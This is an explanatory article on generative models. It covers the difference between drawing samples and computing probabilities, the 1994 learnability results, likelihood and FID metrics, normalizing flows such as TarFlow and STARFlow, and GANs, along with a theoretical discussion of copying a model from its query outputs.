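# Implicit and explicit generative models: drawing samples, computing probabilities, and copying a model through queries

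## Two abilities of a generative model: producing outputs and computing their probability

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new data resembling its training data, such as text, images, speech, music, video, computer code, or protein sequences. Most such models amount to a probability distribution over everything they could produce, and each request draws one output from it. One might also want to know how probable an existing output, such as a particular photograph or paragraph, is under the model. This number, usually stated as a logarithm, is the output's likelihood.

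A model that can produce outputs may be unable to compute their probabilities, and vice versa. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, treats the two as different learning tasks and notes that the popular families of models differ in which tasks they support. The distinction also matters for copying. Companies offer generators through public interfaces, and a customer can collect outputs and train an imitation on them. Whether the original can compute probabilities does not determine whether the imitation can.

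### Generators and evaluators

The precise definitions come from computational learning theory, the study of what an algorithm can learn from examples in a reasonable time. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) defines a *generator* and an *evaluator* for a distribution over strings of n bits. A generator is a circuit that takes truly random bits as input and outputs a string drawn from the distribution. An evaluator is a circuit that takes a string as input and outputs its probability. In both, the number of gates may grow as a polynomial in n, such as n², but not as 2ⁿ.

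The learner in this setting never sees the random bits. It can call an oracle, GEN, which returns one fresh output of the unknown target distribution per call, and from these outputs it must build a generator or an evaluator of its own. To measure how far the learned distribution Q lies from the target P, Kearns and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over all strings y.

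The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per string that a code designed for Q uses on strings from P, compared with a code designed for P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same.

KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), averages over the target's outputs, so it is large when Q gives a low probability to something the target does produce. Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over the copy's outputs and is large when the copy produces things the target would not. Li and Malik (2018) write in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that when a model is too small to fit everything, minimising forward KL leads to a broad distribution spread across the target's modes (its clusters of typical outputs), while minimising reverse KL leads to a narrow one concentrated on a few of them. Maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts a model to make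 its training examples as probable as possible, minimises forward KL.

A class of distributions is *efficiently learnable with a generator* if a single algorithm can learn a generator for every target in the class. Given any error ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a generator whose forward KL from the target is at most ε. A class is *efficiently learnable with an evaluator* if the same holds with an evaluator as the output.

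### Two OR gates

A very small example already separates the two abilities. Flip three fair coins x₁, x₂ and x₃, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and compute two output bits:

y₁ = x₁ OR x₂
y₂ = x₂ OR x₃

Drawing an output takes three coin flips and two gates. Finding the probability of the output (1,1) takes more work, because several inputs lead to it. If x₂ = 1, both gates output 1, which accounts for four of the eight possible inputs. If x₂ = 0, both x₁ and x₃ must be 1, which adds one more. The probability is therefore 5/8, and each of the other three outputs has probability 1/8. Multiplying the separate probabilities of y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 1, which are 3/4 each, would give 9/16, which is slightly too low because both outputs depend on x₂.

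For the same distribution, the two directions of KL give very different results for a copy that always outputs (1,1). Its reverse KL is only log₂(8/5), about 0.68 bits, because the target often outputs (1,1) too. Its forward KL is infinite because the target outputs (0,0) one time in eight, and the copy gives that string probability zero.

With eight inputs, the counting is easy. For larger circuits of the same kind, Kearns and colleagues proved that computing the probability of a given output is #P-hard in general, even when no gate has more than three inputs (a "fan-in" of three). The class #P, read "sharp P", contains problems of counting solutions, where any one proposed solution is easy to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any #P-hard problem.

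The reason is visible in the small example. The probability of (1,1) is the fraction of coin settings that satisfy the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)". A circuit with more gates corresponds to a longer formula, and counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is a known #P-complete problem. The third input to each gate works as a switch. It lets one fixed circuit stand for every formula of a given size, with the choice of output string determining which clauses count. So the difficulty has nothing to do with not knowing the circuit. Someone with the full wiring diagram in hand is still stuck. (The result concerns exact probabilities and the worst choice of output, and some outputs of a given circuit may well be easy to score.)

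A distribution can be easy to learn even if nobody can compute its probabilities. Kearns and colleagues proved this for OR gates by showing that an algorithm that sees only samples can reconstruct the circuit exactly, up to the naming of its inputs. In the two-gate example, the output y₁ is 0 in a quarter of the samples, and 1/4 = 1/2², so its gate has two inputs. The same holds for y₂. Both outputs are 0 together in an eighth of the samples, and 1/8 = 1/2³, so the two gates have three distinct inputs between them. Since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, the gates share one input, and each has one other input of its own.

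The general algorithm adds gates one at a time. It uses the same kind of counting to work out how many inputs each new gate shares with those already in place. A gate can share inputs with many others, but with fan-in k the algorithm only has to examine about 2 log k + 2 gates together. For fixed k, its running time grows roughly as n² log n. The learner ends up with a perfect generator, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no small evaluator exists.

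### Implicit and explicit models

Diggle and Gratton had made the same distinction in statistics ten years earlier, in 1984. They separated "prescribed" models, which come with a formula for the probability of an observation, from "implicit" models, which are procedures for producing observations. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, applied the terms to neural networks. Prescribed models are now more often called *explicit*. Implicit models are natural wherever scientists understand a mechanism well enough to simulate it, as in climate science, ecology and population genetics. The simulator is the model, and it can produce a week of weather without anyone writing down a formula for that week's probability.

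In the neural version, the model draws a vector of random numbers z from a simple distribution and passes it through a network G to get the output x = G(z). The output has a density in principle, and computing it is a continuous version of the OR-gate count. One would have to find every z for which each coordinate of G(z) is at most the corresponding coordinate of x, add up the probability of that region, and differentiate the result with respect to every coordinate of x. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan point out that each step fails for a deep network because the region is impossible to determine, its integral is often unknown even when the region is known, and the derivative has as many dimensions as the output. Li and Malik add that the region may consist of an exponential number of separate pieces.

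Brute force does not help either. Tewari describes the obvious way to turn a generator into an evaluator, which is to run the generator on every string of r random bits, count how many lead to x, and divide by 2ʳ. This takes eight runs for three bits, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Drawing samples until x turns up again is no better when x has a probability like one in 2³⁰⁰.

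An explicit formula does not guarantee easy sampling. A Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network, has a formula that gives each output an unnormalised score. Turning the scores into probabilities means dividing by their sum over all possible outputs, which is generally intractable, and Li and Malik note that sampling can be difficult for the same reason. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that some distributions have probabilities that are easy to learn even though no efficient generator can approximate the distributions. A model can also be both explicit and implicit. One that writes its output one piece at a time has both a formula and a simple way to sample, and Li and Malik count it as both.

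The table compares five families of models and measures computation in network evaluations, meaning forward passes through the model. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it gradually. Their scoring figures follow measurements in *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, two well-known diffusion models took 125 and 206 evaluations to draw an image, and 204 and 248 to score one.

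| Family | Producing one output | Scoring a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | one evaluation per piece (word fragment, pixel), in sequence | exact, usually in a single evaluation |
| Normalizing flow | usually one evaluation | exact density: one pass backwards through the network, plus a determinant |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | one evaluation | no usable formula |
| Energy-based | a long chain of small random steps | one evaluation for a relative score; the true probability needs an intractable sum |
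| Diffusion | typically tens to hundreds of evaluations | a bound, or a density at roughly 200 to 250 evaluations |

Variational autoencoders, which decode an output from a compressed hidden representation (a *latent*), are an intermediate case. They sample in one pass but compute only a lower bound on the likelihood.

### Copying a model through queries

A copier with *query access* to a *target* model can send it inputs, such as prompts, and see the replies, but cannot see the weights. The copier then trains a *copy* on the replies. The GEN oracle of 1994 is a minimal version of such a target. It takes no prompt and returns one output per call. Real services take a prompt, so the copier tries to match a family of distributions, one for each prompt.

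Such cases differ in what the target can compute internally, what its service returns, and what the copy will be able to compute, and these three vary independently. A language model has to compute the probability of each token (a word or fragment of a word) in order to pick one, but its service may return only the text. Some services also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of those token probabilities. An image service that runs a diffusion model could compute a density using a couple of hundred evaluations, but would normally return only the picture. An image service that runs a GAN has no probability to return. All of these services look alike to a customer who gets only outputs.

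The copier can pick any architecture. If the target is a GAN that produces images, for example, the copier can collect a large number of them, write each one as a sequence of pixel values, and train an autoregressive model to predict each value from the ones before it. Unlike the GAN, the finished copy can score any image by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the pixel values. These scores measure how probable an image is under the copy, and they approximate the GAN's probabilities only to the extent that the copy matches the GAN's distribution.

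The copier cannot easily tell how far the copy is from the target. Averaged over the target's outputs, the copy's negative log-likelihood equals the forward KL plus the target's entropy, a measure of how varied the target's outputs are. The copier can estimate this total from samples, but needs the target's own probabilities to split it into its two parts. An average of 9,000 bits per image could come from a perfect copy of a very varied target or a poor copy of a more repetitive one. Even a small forward KL doesn't ensure that the copy is accurate on individual images. Because the forward KL is an average over the target's outputs, the copy's score for an image the target would almost never make can be badly wrong without affecting it much.

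Kearns and colleagues give an example of a copy built differently from its target. The target is a parity circuit, which produces all its output bits at once, each recording whether an odd or even number of certain hidden coins came up heads. Their learner works through the output bits from left to right. If a bit depends in a fixed way on earlier output bits, the learner finds the rule by solving linear equations. Otherwise, the bit behaves like a fresh coin flip. The resulting copy is exact and generates its output one bit at a time, which makes it easy to compute a string's probability. If ℓ of the bits are coin flips, every string that satisfies the rules has probability 1/2^ℓ, and every other string has probability zero.

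Conversely, a copier can learn to sample while only the target's owner can compute probabilities. This happens in another class in the 1994 paper, described there as artificial. Each target is defined by two secret primes, with product N, and a fixed probability r. Each output is N together with a number y, which is a square modulo N with probability r and otherwise a non-square of a particular kind. Anyone who knows the primes can tell squares from non-squares and so compute the probability of any output. The copier does not know the primes and, under a standard cryptographic assumption, cannot learn to compute these probabilities. But it can produce new outputs by keeping a large sample, picking one y from it at random, and multiplying it by a random square modulo N. The product is a square exactly when y is, so the copy produces squares with approximately the right probability, even though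 the copier cannot tell which outputs are squares.

Researchers are still studying when samples are enough to learn a generator. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) credits the 1994 paper with first formalising this problem, now called "learning-to-sample". It also cites a 2025 result that, for some Ising models, which describe large numbers of interacting two-valued spins, learning-to-sample can be easier than recovering the model's parameters. This matters for copying a model, because a useful copy has to match the target's outputs but can work quite differently inside.

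### Bits per dimension and FID

Two measures dominate work on image models, one for each ability.

*Bits per dimension* measures likelihood. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to an image, divided by the number of values in that image, so lower is better. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. A model that treats all 256 levels of every colour value as equally likely scores 8 bits per dimension, and good diffusion models score below 3. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that the score is also the average number of bits per value that lossless compression would need with a code designed around the model.

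Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, while many models define a continuous density, which can be arbitrarily high at isolated points. A model could therefore get a misleadingly high score by placing narrow spikes of density at the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each value before scoring. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-likelihood then never exceeds that of a matching model over whole numbers, so the published figure, if wrong, is too low.

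The *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, measures samples and needs no probabilities. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for GANs, which have no likelihood to report. One feeds real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and records the activity of its last pooling layer. One then computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of these features for each set of images and takes

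FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical statistics give zero. When Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, the FID rose steadily with the damage. They used 50,000 generated images, and the number matters: in tests by *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), halving it to 25,000 raised the FID by 0.66 on average, a large error now that good models score around 2 on CIFAR-10.

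A copier can compute the FID between its copy's outputs and the target's from query access alone. Bits per dimension requires an evaluator, which computes the probability a model assigns to an image. If the copy has an evaluator, the copier can measure how well the copy predicts the target's images, but it can't compute the target's own bits per dimension unless the service reveals enough information to do so.

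### Why good samples and good likelihoods come apart

Theis and colleagues use two constructions to show that, for high-dimensional data, neither measure can substitute for the other.

Suppose a lookup table stores the training images and returns one at random, with noise too faint to see. Its samples look perfect, and its FID against the training set would be close to zero. But its likelihood on new images is very low, because it puts almost no probability away from the stored ones.

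A mixture that outputs white noise 99% of the time and otherwise samples from an excellent model p produces almost nothing but bad samples, yet its log-likelihood is close to p's. It gives any image at least one hundredth of the probability that p gives it, so the log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats (natural-log units) or 6.64 bits. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 0.002 bits per dimension, too little to notice in most published comparisons. Conversely, if a model has good likelihoods but ugly samples, a mixture that uses the lookup table 99% of the time and that model otherwise will produce convincing samples 99% of the time, and the log-likelihood will again fall by at most log 100.

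Sample quality and likelihood can also diverge in models used in practice. *Flow-GAN* (2017) found that GANs combined "poor log-likelihoods and great samples" without memorising their data, so a lookup table can't explain the result. Among diffusion models, *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that better likelihoods often go with slightly worse FID. Esfandiari and colleagues tested two diffusion models on CIFAR-10. EDM, designed for image quality, has the better FID, 2.02, but needs 3.21 bits per dimension. VDM, designed for likelihood, has a worse FID of 9.37 but needs only 2.64 bits per dimension, which saves about 1,750 bits over a whole image.

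Esfandiari and colleagues attribute this to the noise levels each model concentrates on. Likelihood depends heavily on fine pixel statistics that viewers hardly notice, while visual quality depends mostly on the overall structure of the image. They therefore used EDM for the early, very noisy steps and VDM for the last ones. The combination reached an FID of 2.01 at 2.63 bits per dimension, without retraining. The two goals are therefore compatible, but success at one is poor evidence of success at the other, and a copy that produces convincing images may still estimate the target's probabilities badly.

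The same caution applies to single images. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) ranked 12,000 images from a diffusion model by the likelihood that the model itself assigned them. The highest-ranked images were simple pictures with clean backgrounds, whatever their quality. Someone who used a copied model's likelihoods to pick the best images would probably select many with plain backgrounds.

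## Autoregressive models and normalizing flows: exact probabilities by construction

Autoregressive models and normalizing flows can both generate outputs and compute their exact probabilities or densities. An autoregressive model builds its output one piece at a time and computes the probability of each piece. A normalizing flow turns random noise into an output through reversible steps. For images, however, the flows that make the best pictures compute an exact density only for a noisy or compressed version of the picture.

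### The chain rule

The chain rule of probability breaks any distribution over sequences into next-token probabilities:

p(y₁, y₂, …, y_T) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁),

where the bar means "given". The rule involves no approximation. An autoregressive model is a network that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next, so multiplying its answers gives the likelihood of the whole sequence.

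Suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and, after "good", gives "morning" a probability of 0.5. The probability of "good morning" is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Other continuations of "good" have a total probability of 0.3, and sequences that start differently have 0.4. These probabilities always sum to 1 because the network's last layer makes the next-token probabilities sum to 1 at every step. To normalize its probabilities, an autoregressive model therefore only sums over its vocabulary at each step, rather than over all possible outputs as a Boltzmann machine must.

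In practice, software adds logarithms (here ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 = −1.20) because a product of thousands of probabilities would be too small for a computer to store. If there is a prompt, every factor is also conditional on it. The output stops at a special end token, which has its own probability.

To sample, the model draws the first token from its distribution, appends it to the input, computes the distribution of the second token, draws that token, and so on. A thousand tokens take a thousand network evaluations, which must run one after another because each needs the token drawn in the previous step.

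A Transformer, the usual network for text, can score a finished text without this wait because all the tokens are already there. Its causal mask stops each position from using later tokens, so it can compute all thousand next-token distributions in one evaluation. The evaluator then looks up the probability of the token that actually came next in each. Sampling takes a similar amount of arithmetic, because a sampler stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, but graphics processors are much faster at doing a thousand calculations side by side than one after another. Maximum-likelihood training benefits from the same parallelism, since it consists of scoring examples and adjusting the weights. Older recurrent networks have to step through the text even when scoring.

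The same method works for images treated as sequences of pixel values, but the sequences are very long. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this length makes training and sampling slow. Many image models therefore compress the picture into a shorter sequence of discrete tokens, which loses some detail. Flows avoid this loss by working with continuous values.

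### Change of variables

A normalizing flow draws a vector z from a distribution with a simple density, usually the standard normal, and passes it through an invertible function to get the output x. A GAN generates samples in a similar way, but in a flow exactly one z produces each x, and applying the inverse function to x gives that z.

Suppose x = 2z + 1, where z is standard normal. The output x = 3 can only come from z = 1, where the normal density is about 0.242. The function doubles lengths, so it maps a short interval around z = 1 to one twice as long around x = 3. Both intervals contain the same probability, so the density at x = 3 is half as large, about 0.121.

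In general, write f for the inverse function, which takes x back to z, and p₀ for the density of z. The probability in a small interval is the same before and after, so p(x)·|dx| = p₀(z)·|dz|, and therefore p(x) = p₀(f(x)) · |df/dx|. For an output with many values, the derivative becomes a determinant:

log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The matrix ∂f/∂x, called the Jacobian, holds the derivative of every component of z with respect to every component of x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume. If a flow has several layers, their log-determinants add.

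Both requirements on the layers follow from this formula. If a layer were not invertible, several values of z could lead to the same x, and computing the probability of x would require finding them all and adding their contributions, as with a GAN. The determinant must be quick to compute because training computes it for every layer and every image. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so a layer's Jacobian has about 151 million entries, and computing a determinant of that size takes on the order of a trillion operations. Invertibility also requires z to have as many values as x, so a flow cannot start from a short noise vector as GANs do.

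Early image flows such as RealNVP and Glow used coupling layers, which leave half of the values unchanged and use them to compute a shift and a scale for the other half. Coupling layers are fast to compute in both directions, but each one makes only a simple change to the data.

### Fast scoring or fast sampling

An autoregressive flow computes the shift and scale of each value from all the values before it:

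xᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ·zᵢ, and in reverse zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where a network computes μᵢ and σᵢ from x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁. Since zᵢ doesn't depend on later values of x, every Jacobian entry on one side of the diagonal is zero. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, here 1/σ₁ × 1/σ₂ × ….

For example, let x₁ = 2z₁ + 1 and x₂ = x₁ + 3z₂. To score the output (3, 3), one computes z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, in either order or at the same time, because x₁ and x₂ are both known. The density is 0.242 × 0.399 / (2 × 3), or about 0.016. To draw a new output, one must compute x₁ before x₂.

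*STARFlow-V* (2025) shows that a single layer of this kind is equivalent to an autoregressive model that predicts a normal distribution for each value. *STARFlow2* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) calls this "next Gaussian prediction". A normal distribution has only one peak, so a single layer cannot represent a pixel that is likely to be either black or white but not gray. Stacking layers that run through the image in alternating directions solves this problem. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen et al., 2025) proves that three or more such layers can approximate any continuous density.

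Each extra layer makes sampling slower. *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flow with 8 layers and 256 image patches, which needs 8 × 256 = 2,048 sequential steps to draw one image. The same flow needs only one parallel pass through the 8 layers to score an image.

An inverse autoregressive flow reverses this trade-off. It computes μᵢ and σᵢ from the earlier noise values z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁ instead of the earlier outputs. All the noise is available from the start, so the flow can compute every xᵢ at once. Scoring an image the flow didn't generate is slow, because it has to recover z₁ before it can compute the shift and scale that give z₂, and so on. The flow can score its own samples quickly, since it already has the noise that produced them. Kingma and colleagues introduced the design in 2016 for variational inference, which requires a model to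 score only its own samples.

### Dequantization

Flows compute densities for continuous values, so scoring image files with them requires adding the uniform noise described earlier, a step called dequantization. For example, a pixel value of 3 becomes a random number between 3 and 4.

The model's probability for the whole number 3 is then the area under its density between 3 and 4. For the flow x = 2z + 1, this area is about 0.0918, or 3.445 bits. Published scores are usually based on the log-density averaged over the added noise instead, because the area is intractable for a whole image. In this example, the average gives 3.468 bits. So a flow's likelihood is exact for the noisy values but is a slightly pessimistic bound for the original image file.

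Densities also depend on the units of measurement. Many image models rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1, which makes each unit interval 128 times narrower and the density 128 times higher per value. Without a correction, this would improve the score by log₂ 128 = 7 bits per dimension even if the model stayed the same. The formula for bits per dimension in *StAD* (2026) therefore adds an offset, which is 7 for this rescaling.

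### The revival of flows for images

Interest in normalizing flows fell around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion and Transformer-based models succeeded, according to the technical history *Image Generation Models* (2026). The revival began in December 2024 with Apple's TarFlow, presented in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). TarFlow cuts an image into patches, passes them through a stack of autoregressive flow layers, each a Transformer, and reverses the patch order between layers.

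TarFlow scored 2.99 bits per dimension on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, against 3.69 for Flow++, the best earlier flow in the comparison, and 3.20 for the best diffusion-type model. Zhai and colleagues described their result as the first below 3, but *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* lists a diffusion model from earlier in 2024 at 2.95, and its own model reached 2.91 in October 2025. The diffusion scores are upper bounds, so the true values may be lower. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because shrunken ImageNet photographs circulate in more than one release. At 32 × 32 pixels, one diffusion model scored 3.44 on one release and 3.69 on another.

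The TarFlow model with the record likelihood and the one that makes good pictures were trained with different noise. When Zhai and colleagues used ordinary dequantization noise, which gave the record likelihood, sampling ran into constant numerical problems and produced no sensible images. They suspect that such narrow noise leaves the data in a very thin region of space, which the flow must stretch to fill a whole normal distribution. For good pictures, they used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on the −1 to 1 pixel scale, about twenty times that of dequantization noise.

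A flow trained on noisy images produces noisy images, so TarFlow needs a final step to clean them:

x = y + σ²·∇ log p(y).

Here y is the noisy image, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the gradient ∇ log p(y) points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues point out in *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) that the change-of-variables formula does not cover this step. TarFlow can therefore compute the exact density of y, but not of the clean image x.

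TarFlow's image quality also depends on guidance, a method that exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the requested class. In one test at 64 × 64 pixels, guidance lowered the FID from 25.3 to 5.7. A version with coupling layers instead of autoregressive ones had a guided FID of 20.4 in the same test, which helps explain why earlier flows fell behind. A guided flow still has an exact density for its noisy images, but this density differs from the one the flow learned in training.

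STARFlow, from June 2025, runs the flow on the latents of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and decodes them again. It also puts most of its computation into one deep layer, followed by a few shallow ones. At 256 × 256 pixels, the original TarFlow design had an FID of 5.56. The new arrangement of layers reduced this to 4.69, and moving to latents reduced it further to 2.40. The model now computes exact densities for latents with added noise, which a decoder then turns into a picture.

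In December 2025, Lu and colleagues introduced BiFlow to speed up sampling. It uses an autoregressive flow to map images to noise and trains a second network to approximate the reverse mapping in one evaluation. Excluding the decoder, generating an image on Google's TPU chips took 0.29 milliseconds, compared with 65 for an exact inverse of similar size. The images were also better, which Lu and colleagues attribute partly to training the second network to reconstruct real images. But because the second network is not the flow's exact inverse, the probabilities the flow assigns to images are not the probabilities with which BiFlow generates them.

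In April 2026, Chen and colleagues addressed what they call the "noise dilemma". Training with little noise gives pictures with rich texture but poor overall structure, while training with a lot of noise gives good structure but blurry details. Their iterative TarFlow is trained on a range of noise levels. It first generates a very noisy image, patch by patch, then denoises it in about ten steps, using the gradient of its own log-density at each noise level. Some failures remain at 256 × 256 pixels, such as entirely black backgrounds.

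The table compares these models with the best diffusion or flow-matching model in the same paper's comparison tables. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. Lower FID is better.

| Model | Image size | FID | Best diffusion-type FID | What the exact density covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TarFlow, December 2024 | 64 | 2.66 | 1.55 | noisy image |
| TarFlow, December 2024 | 128 | 5.03 | 1.94 | noisy image |
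| STARFlow, June 2025 | 256 | 2.40 | 2.06 | noisy latents |
| STARFlow, June 2025 | 512 | 3.00 | 1.25 | noisy latents |
| BiFlow, December 2025 | 256 | 2.39 | 1.13 | none for its own samples |
| Iterative TarFlow, April 2026 | 64 | 1.68 | 1.55 | noisy image |
| Iterative TarFlow, April 2026 | 128 | 2.44 | 1.94 | noisy image |
| Iterative TarFlow, April 2026 | 256 | 3.32 | 1.38 | noisy image |
| Normalizing flow map (NFM-D), October 2026 | 64 | 4.59 | 1.36 | clean image |

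Flows have nearly caught up with diffusion models on small images, but not on larger ones. Even the small-image comparison somewhat favors flows, since the diffusion FIDs of 1.55 and 1.36 both date from 2022. A newer model, from *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for High-Quality Image Generation* (2026), reached 1.92 at 64 × 64 pixels with 134 million parameters. Iterative TarFlow did better at that size, but with 770 million parameters. At 256 × 256 pixels, the newer model reached 1.38, well ahead of iterative TarFlow, which reached 2.32 even when working on latents. Comparing STARFlow with its closest rival in the table also favors STARFlow, because Lu and colleagues list a 2024 diffusion model with an FID of 1.42.

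Only the model in the last row gives an exact density for the clean image. Ruscio and colleagues train a single flow to map pure noise to any chosen noise level, including none, so it needs no separate cleaning step. Its FID of 4.59 is much worse than that of diffusion models, but it is small, with 123 million parameters. In their tests, an ordinary TarFlow-style model of the same size had an FID of 4.89 with the cleaning step, so exactness did not reduce quality at that size. A second version of their model makes better pictures, with an FID of 3.60, but rounding errors can make it impossible to invert in practice. Ruscio and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce TarFlow's published FID of 2.90 for a medium-sized model and found no independent reproduction.

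### Which current generators are autoregressive

Most large language models are autoregressive. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes it as an autoregressive model that takes in and produces text, audio and images. A 2025 addendum describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive too, unlike OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. For speech and images, the token probabilities are not the probabilities of the finished output, because a decoder still has to turn the tokens into audio or an image.

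Apple's STARFlow2, from May 2026, combines text and images by joining Qwen2.5-VL, an existing model that reads images and writes text, to an autoregressive flow. Both work from left to right through the same sequence. STARFlow2 computes a probability for each text token and a density for the latents of each image.

Autoregressive models are less common among dedicated image and video generators. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-Based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the most successful of these generators as diffusion and flow-matching models, citing work from Black Forest Labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others.

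Public documentation of many commercial models is incomplete. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that the model was trained to predict the next token but did not disclose further details of its architecture. Text output doesn't show that a model is autoregressive either, since Google DeepMind demonstrated an experimental text generator based on diffusion in 2025. A company can also replace the model behind a service without announcing a change of architecture, so a system card is reliable only for the version it describes.

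### What this allows a copier

A copier can train an autoregressive model or a normalizing flow by maximum likelihood, using only the target's outputs, and can use held-out outputs to check whether the copy is still improving. Likelihood can be a poor guide to image quality across different kinds of models, but Zhai and colleagues found that the training loss and FID of their flows improved together. A copier who trains a flow on images must still choose between the narrow noise that gives meaningful scores for image files and the wider noise that gives good pictures.

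If the target belongs to one of these families, its owner could return exact scores with almost no extra computation. An autoregressive model has already computed the probability of every token it drew. An autoregressive flow has already computed every zᵢ and σᵢ, and the log-density follows from them by simple addition, although for a model like TarFlow it would describe the image before cleaning. Owners also have their own reason to compute likelihoods: Ai and colleagues note that common methods for fine-tuning a model with rewards or human preferences rely on them.

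Someone copying a model could use the target's log-probabilities for its own outputs to estimate the target's entropy, which is needed to calculate the forward KL and which the outputs alone don't provide. If the target's outputs have an average log-probability of −120 nats under the target and −125 nats under the copy, the forward KL is 5 nats.

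## GANs and energy-based models: samples without probabilities, and relative probabilities without samples

A normalizing flow has an exact density because its layers are invertible and its noise has as many values as its output. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, doesn't need to meet either restriction. It produces an image in one network evaluation but has no usable density. An energy-based model has a formula for unnormalized probabilities. Two evaluations are enough to compute how much more probable one given image is than another, but producing an image or computing the actual probability of one takes a long computation.

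### Adding up the noise vectors

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, which train two networks together, in 2014. The generator turns a noise vector z into an image G(z). The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Neither adjustment requires computing the generator's probability of producing a given image, so the generator can be almost any network.

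The density of its outputs still exists in simple cases. Let x = z², where z is standard normal. The output x = 1 can come from z = 1 or z = −1, and the normal density is about 0.242 at both. The function doubles lengths near each of these points, so each contributes half of 0.242, and the density at x = 1 is 0.121 + 0.121 = 0.242. In general, for a function of one variable,

p(x) = Σ p₀(z) / |G′(z)|, summed over every z with G(z) = x,

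where p₀ is the density of the noise and G′ is the derivative of G. For a flow, this sum has a single term. With more noise values than output values, it becomes an integral. If x = z₁² + z₂², for example, every point on a circle of radius 1 gives x = 1, and integrating around the circle gives a density of about 0.303. For a deep network, nobody has a practical way to list all the noise vectors behind a given image.

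Most GANs instead have far fewer noise values than pixel values. Suppose one number z produces the pair (z, z²). All the outputs lie on a parabola, which has no area. The pair (1, 1.1) is off the parabola, so its density is zero. The density on the parabola is infinite, because all the probability is concentrated on zero area. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that the set of possible outputs likewise has zero volume whenever the noise has fewer dimensions than the image. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) points out that, with probability 1, a natural image has zero density under such a GAN. The forward KL from real photographs to the GAN is then infinite, even if the GAN's pictures look good.

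Saving the picture as a file does give it an ordinary probability. Software rounds each colour value to a whole number, so the probability of a file is the total probability of all noise vectors whose outputs round to it. Computing this probability is the OR-gate counting problem again, with a deep network in place of the gates. One-step generators distilled from diffusion models have the same difficulty.

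### Scoring a blurred version of the GAN

One workaround is to change the model slightly. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every output spreads the thin sheet of possible images into the space around it, so that every image has a positive density:

p_σ(x) = the average, over random z, of p_σ(x|z),

where p_σ(x|z) is the density of a normal distribution centred on G(z). The obvious way to estimate this average is to draw many noise vectors at random. But almost none of them produces a picture resembling x, so the estimate depends on rare lucky draws. Kernel density estimation, long the standard way to score GANs, is this method under another name.

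Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, used annealed importance sampling instead. The method moves z gradually towards noise vectors that produce something like x, by way of a series of intermediate distributions:

f_β(z) = p₀(z) · p_σ(x|z)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1.

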